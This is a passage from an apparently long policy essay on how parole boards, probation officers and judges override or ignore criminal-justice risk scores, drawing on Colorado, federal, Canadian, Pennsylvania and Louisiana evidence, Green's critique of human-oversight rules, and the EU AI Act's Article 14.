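The reversal is hard to explain by members' other aims if those aims stayed the same. If members had been refusing low-risk people because they thought the crimes deserved more punishment, they would have had to change their minds about those crimes by 2020 and change them back by 2023. Gaes and Laskorunsky's model also suggests that members' priorities changed little, since readiness had about three times as much influence as risk both before and after the pandemic began.

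Fear of blame explains the rise in releases better. When the governor and legislature want fewer prisoners, refusing parole also has a visible drawback, and a member who releases someone has political cover. Gaes and Laskorunsky cite Wilson's study of Tennessee, where the parole grant rate rose when prison beds ran short and fell when there were enough.

But blame doesn't explain the timing of the decline. The murder arrest of May 2020 soon ended the governor's emergency order, but single members kept granting parole at nearly the same rate for another fiscal year. The big drop came after that, with no obvious scandal to trigger it. So fear of blame probably matters, but one bad case isn't enough to make members suddenly grant parole less often.

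Nobody knows whether the additional releases led to more crime. Gaes and Laskorunsky had planned to compare reoffending, but Colorado officials convinced them that it could not be measured reliably during the pandemic.

### Officers who adjust a risk score

Probation officers also override risk scores, and their decisions are easier to evaluate than parole boards' decisions. The people they supervise are already in the community, so researchers can see who reoffends regardless of what the officer decides. This avoids the selective labels problem, although the officer's decision can still affect the outcome.

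*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) covers 259,571 people under federal supervision in the United States. The federal tool scores 15 items and sorts people into four levels, which determine how closely officers supervise them. Officers changed the level for 27,480 people, or 10.6 percent, and raised it for all but about 250 of them.

Roughly half of these overrides followed a policy for certain groups, mostly people convicted of sex offenses, whom officers nearly always moved to the top level. Officers made the rest on their own judgment. The researchers counted new arrests within two years among the people with overrides.

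| Level | People, by original score | People, after the override | Arrested, by original score | Arrested, after the override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12,766 | 175 | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Low/moderate | 9,452 | 5,503 | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Moderate | 5,229 | 4,801 | 27.9% | 16.9% |
| High | 33 | 17,001 | 18.2% | 16.9% |

The original levels separated people fairly well, apart from the tiny high group. After the overrides, the moderate and high groups had the same arrest rate, because officers had filled the high group with people unlikely to be arrested. The tool's AUC for these people fell from 0.67 to 0.56, which is not much better than chance. For the officers' own judgments alone, it fell only to 0.63.

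Closer supervision might have prevented some arrests, which would make sound overrides look mistaken. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall arrest rate was 15.0 percent under both the original and the adjusted risk levels, but the two rates have to match because they count the same people. Still, supervision would have to be remarkably effective to justify the officers' decisions. Of the low-risk people whose levels they overrode, almost half were moved straight to the top level, and only 7 percent of the whole group had a new arrest.

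A better defense of overrides is that the study counts every arrest equally. An officer who watches a sex offender closely may be worried about a rare but very serious crime, which a general risk score predicts poorly.

The officers' reasons look much like those of parole board members. Drug and alcohol problems, which the tool already scores, came up in 25 percent of the discretionary overrides whose reasons the researchers could code. The federal rules require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for each override, but the overrides still made the predictions worse.

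Canadian research gives similar results. Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021), in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, used records of 40,539 people in Ontario. Staff overrode the risk level in 15.4 percent of cases and raised it in 94.1 percent of those overrides. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. The use of overrides also varied with gender, race and type of offense.

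Staff sometimes lower the risk level instead. Cohen and colleagues describe a study by Guay and Parent of 3,646 Canadians on probation or released from custody, in which staff lowered the level in 144 of 237 overrides. Predictions for the overridden group got worse there too. In this research, excessive caution is therefore only part of the problem. The people making the changes didn't know enough, or didn't use what they knew well enough, to improve on the score.

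### Judges who ignored a score

An official can also ignore a tool without recording an override. In 2020 Pennsylvania introduced a risk instrument to help judges find candidates for alternatives to ordinary sentences. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 15 of the state's criminal judges, along with probation officers and staff of the sentencing commission that built the instrument. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it, calling it "useless" and "a non-thing."

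Even judges who strongly supported risk assessment disliked this tool, so distrust of algorithms was not the main reason. After years of public criticism, the commission had removed most of the tool's content. Judges didn't see the score, only a small box that suggested getting more information, usually through a probation department report, if the person was at low or high risk. Counties already had their own habits about when to order such reports, and judges were poorly informed about the tool.

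Only 17 percent of the judges whom Pruss approached took part, and they were probably more familiar with such tools than most. But the commission's own data also showed no effect on sentencing, so although Pennsylvania formally had human oversight of an algorithm, there was hardly anything to oversee.

### Green's argument

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful." Green argues that all three approaches fail because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong.

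People defer to algorithms too much in some settings. For example, London police officers judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. In others they override them too much, as American judges do when they detain defendants whom a pretrial tool suggested releasing. Training reduces excessive deference but doesn't eliminate it, and explaining how an algorithm works can make people trust its mistakes more.

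Green also argues that oversight rules can do harm, because they make officials comfortable with tools they would otherwise reject. And if something goes wrong, an agency can blame the official who followed or overrode the tool instead of the leaders who bought it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS in sentencing, partly because they could overrule it. But the court also upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that it would have been the same without the score, and there is no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence.

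Green proposes "institutional oversight." Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing and show evidence that the planned human checks work. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. Green thinks that if officials often need to override a tool, they should fix it or stop using it.

Evidence from parole supports much of this, but not the worry about deference. Colorado's board members reject their guideline too often to be called deferential, and Berk's forecasts in Pennsylvania changed only a modest share of decisions. The point about comfort fits better, since most board chairs call risk tools essential but rank the crime above the score. Such a board can call its process evidence-based while giving the evidence little weight.

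The advice to fix the tool is harder to apply. Alabama's board did roughly that when it rewrote its guideline, which sharply raised members' agreement with it but hardly changed how many people got parole. Frequent overrides are a sign that members disagree with the formula, but someone still has to work out which is wrong.

### The case for discretion

The best reply to Green is that the formula will always leave out some relevant facts and values. Green sets out much of this case. Public policies have vague and conflicting goals, and a rule written in advance can't cover every situation. Many people also think a decision about someone's liberty should respond to that person's circumstances. A risk score doesn't account for a recent threat that a parole board member may know about, or for punishment, which some states' laws let the board consider.

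Discretion has also sometimes improved on an algorithm. Pruss cites a study of child-neglect screening in Pennsylvania, where staff narrowed a racial gap that the tool's recommendations would have produced. Judges in Virginia often didn't follow a sentencing tool that would have lengthened young people's sentences. In other cases, discretion made outcomes worse. Judges in Kentucky ignored a tool's lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which widened the racial gap in pretrial release.

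So the reply shows that officials should be able to override a score, but not that they use this power well on average. The federal study is fairly strong evidence that they often don't use it well when the question is only about prediction. The case for discretion is stronger when an official has new, specific facts, such as a recent threat or a stroke that has left someone unable to walk, than when the official has only a general feeling that the score is too low.

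### Rules that limit discretion

The mildest limit on overrides is a duty to give reasons. Colorado has required reasons for as long as it has had its guideline, and in that time denials have ranged from 22 to 48 percent of suggested releases. The requirement doesn't hold members to any standard, but it is still worth having because it produces a record that courts and researchers can use.

Under Hawaii's penal code, the parole authority must release people at the end of their minimum term if a validated assessment rates them as low-risk, unless an exception applies, such as recent misconduct or a pending felony charge. This presumption means that a low-risk score normally leads to release, and the board needs a listed reason to refuse. How much this limits the board's discretion depends on how broad the exceptions are.

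Colorado considered something similar in 2025. Its 2019 law makes refusal harder only for low-risk people who already have an approved parole plan. Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 25-1214* (2025) would have replaced this with a presumption of parole for low- and very-low-risk people whom the guideline favors, excluding those convicted of the most serious felonies. The board could not have refused them for a weak parole plan or for unfinished treatment that they could complete after release. Members often deny parole because of weak plans and unmet treatment needs, so this limit might have mattered more than the presumption, which remained "subject to the final discretion of the parole board."

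The bill didn't pass. It got through three House committees, the last by 6 votes to 5, but the House postponed it on the floor on April 21, 2025, the last action recorded in Colorado General Assembly's *Appropriate Use of Prison Beds* (2025).

A narrower law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-036* (2026), followed. Its emergency measures begin after 30 days with fewer than 4 percent of prison beds empty. The prison system then sends the board a list of people who are past their eligibility date, have a favorable parole plan, and are either in minimum custody or at no more than medium risk. Refusing parole to anyone on the list takes a majority of the full board.

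Governor Polis signed the new law after an earlier version of its measures had achieved little. According to Colorado Newsline's *Bills to address Colorado prison overcrowding become law with governor's signature*, only a couple dozen people had won parole in the roughly nine months since the old measures took effect. The new law gives board members a reason to grant parole when prisons are full, but crowding has nothing to do with how dangerous a prisoner is.

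### Louisiana: a score that bars a hearing

Louisiana has taken away much of its parole board's discretion to release people. In 2024 it abolished parole for nearly everyone who commits a crime after August 1 of that year. Most people already in prison can still apply, but only if a computerized score called TIGER rates them as low-risk and they have had a clean disciplinary record for three years, up from one. According to WRKF (2026), Louisiana is the only state that uses a risk score to bar people from parole automatically. TIGER does not take into account anything a prisoner has done to change, and its designers didn't intend it for individual parole decisions.

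ProPublica's *An algorithm deemed this nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner a ‘moderate risk’* (2025) describes Alexander, who uses a wheelchair and was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug crimes. He had a clean disciplinary record, but two months before his scheduled parole hearing, officials wrote that his score had made him ineligible. ProPublica reports that a history of parole violations counts heavily in the score, and that Alexander had broken parole on a 1994 drug conviction by drinking and staying out after curfew. About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, have moderate or high risk ratings, although not all of them would otherwise be eligible for parole.

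ProPublica found that the board held 1,785 hearings in the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office and 714 in the two years after. The stricter disciplinary rule contributed to this drop, so the score does not explain all of it.

Louisiana's rule stops the parole board from releasing prisoners against the risk score, but the board can still refuse parole to a prisoner whose low score earned a hearing. The state's rate of agreement between scores and decisions would improve because one kind of disagreement has become impossible. Alexander's case is the clearest argument for keeping discretion. Whatever one thinks of the average override, a board that had met him could have taken account of his blindness and his wheelchair.

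Hawaii's rule is easier to defend than Louisiana's because it allows exceptions for unusual cases, though both give a risk score more power over the parole board. Adding an exception for serious illness or old age to Louisiana's rule would fix its worst results while keeping the rule in place.

### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers "high-risk" systems. These include some tools that authorities use to assess whether a person will reoffend. The companies that build them must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

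- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely

A separate article requires organizations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

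The original law applied these duties to tools that predict reoffending from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. None of the boards in the table above is in the European Union, and a hand-designed points scale might not count as an AI system under the law.

Article 14 is mostly about the powers overseers have. Colorado's parole board members already have most of these powers. They can see how the guideline works and can reject its advice by typing a reason. They had the same powers in fiscal 2020 and fiscal 2023 but used them in opposite ways. Oversight could therefore satisfy Article 14 and still be poor, and an agency would need some measure of results to tell good oversight from bad.

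### Measures that would show whether oversight works

A board should publish more than its agreement rate. It should at least report the two override rates separately, for each member and each racial group, with enough detail to show whether the cases were similar. Gaes and Laskorunsky also suggest setting an expected range of grant rates based on applicants' risk and readiness. Texas does something like this with its guideline levels. In Colorado, where the mix of applicants changed little, such a range would probably have flagged fiscal 2020, fiscal 2023 or both, while the agreement rate flagged neither.

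These figures show what a board does, but not whether its decisions are right. To judge that, analysts need to compare people's outcomes with what their scores predicted, which is easier for releases against the guideline than for denials. Suppose the scores imply that 75 of the 151 people whom Colorado's single members released against the guideline in fiscal 2023 would reoffend. If about 75 do, the members' extra knowledge added nothing to the forecast. If only 45 do, the members noticed something the scores missed, since chance would rarely produce a gap that big.

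Refusals are harder to evaluate, but Colorado could partly do so with a comparison it doesn't seem to have made. In 378 of the 934 denials against the guideline, the person's mandatory release date came before the next hearing. Those people left prison soon afterward, so analysts could compare their reoffending with that of people in the same cell of the grid whom members paroled. If the refused people did no worse, the members' worries were mostly unfounded. The comparison would not cover people with years left to serve, whom a board may refuse for different reasons. For them, the best evidence would come from a randomized trial.

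Boards could also publish the harm from both kinds of mistake side by side. The other 556 people had to wait for another hearing, which in Colorado usually comes within a year. That is up to about 550 additional years in prison from one year's single-member denials against the guideline. Publishing this figure next to the number of crimes committed by the 151 people released against the guideline would make needless refusals a little more visible, and members might have less reason to prefer them.
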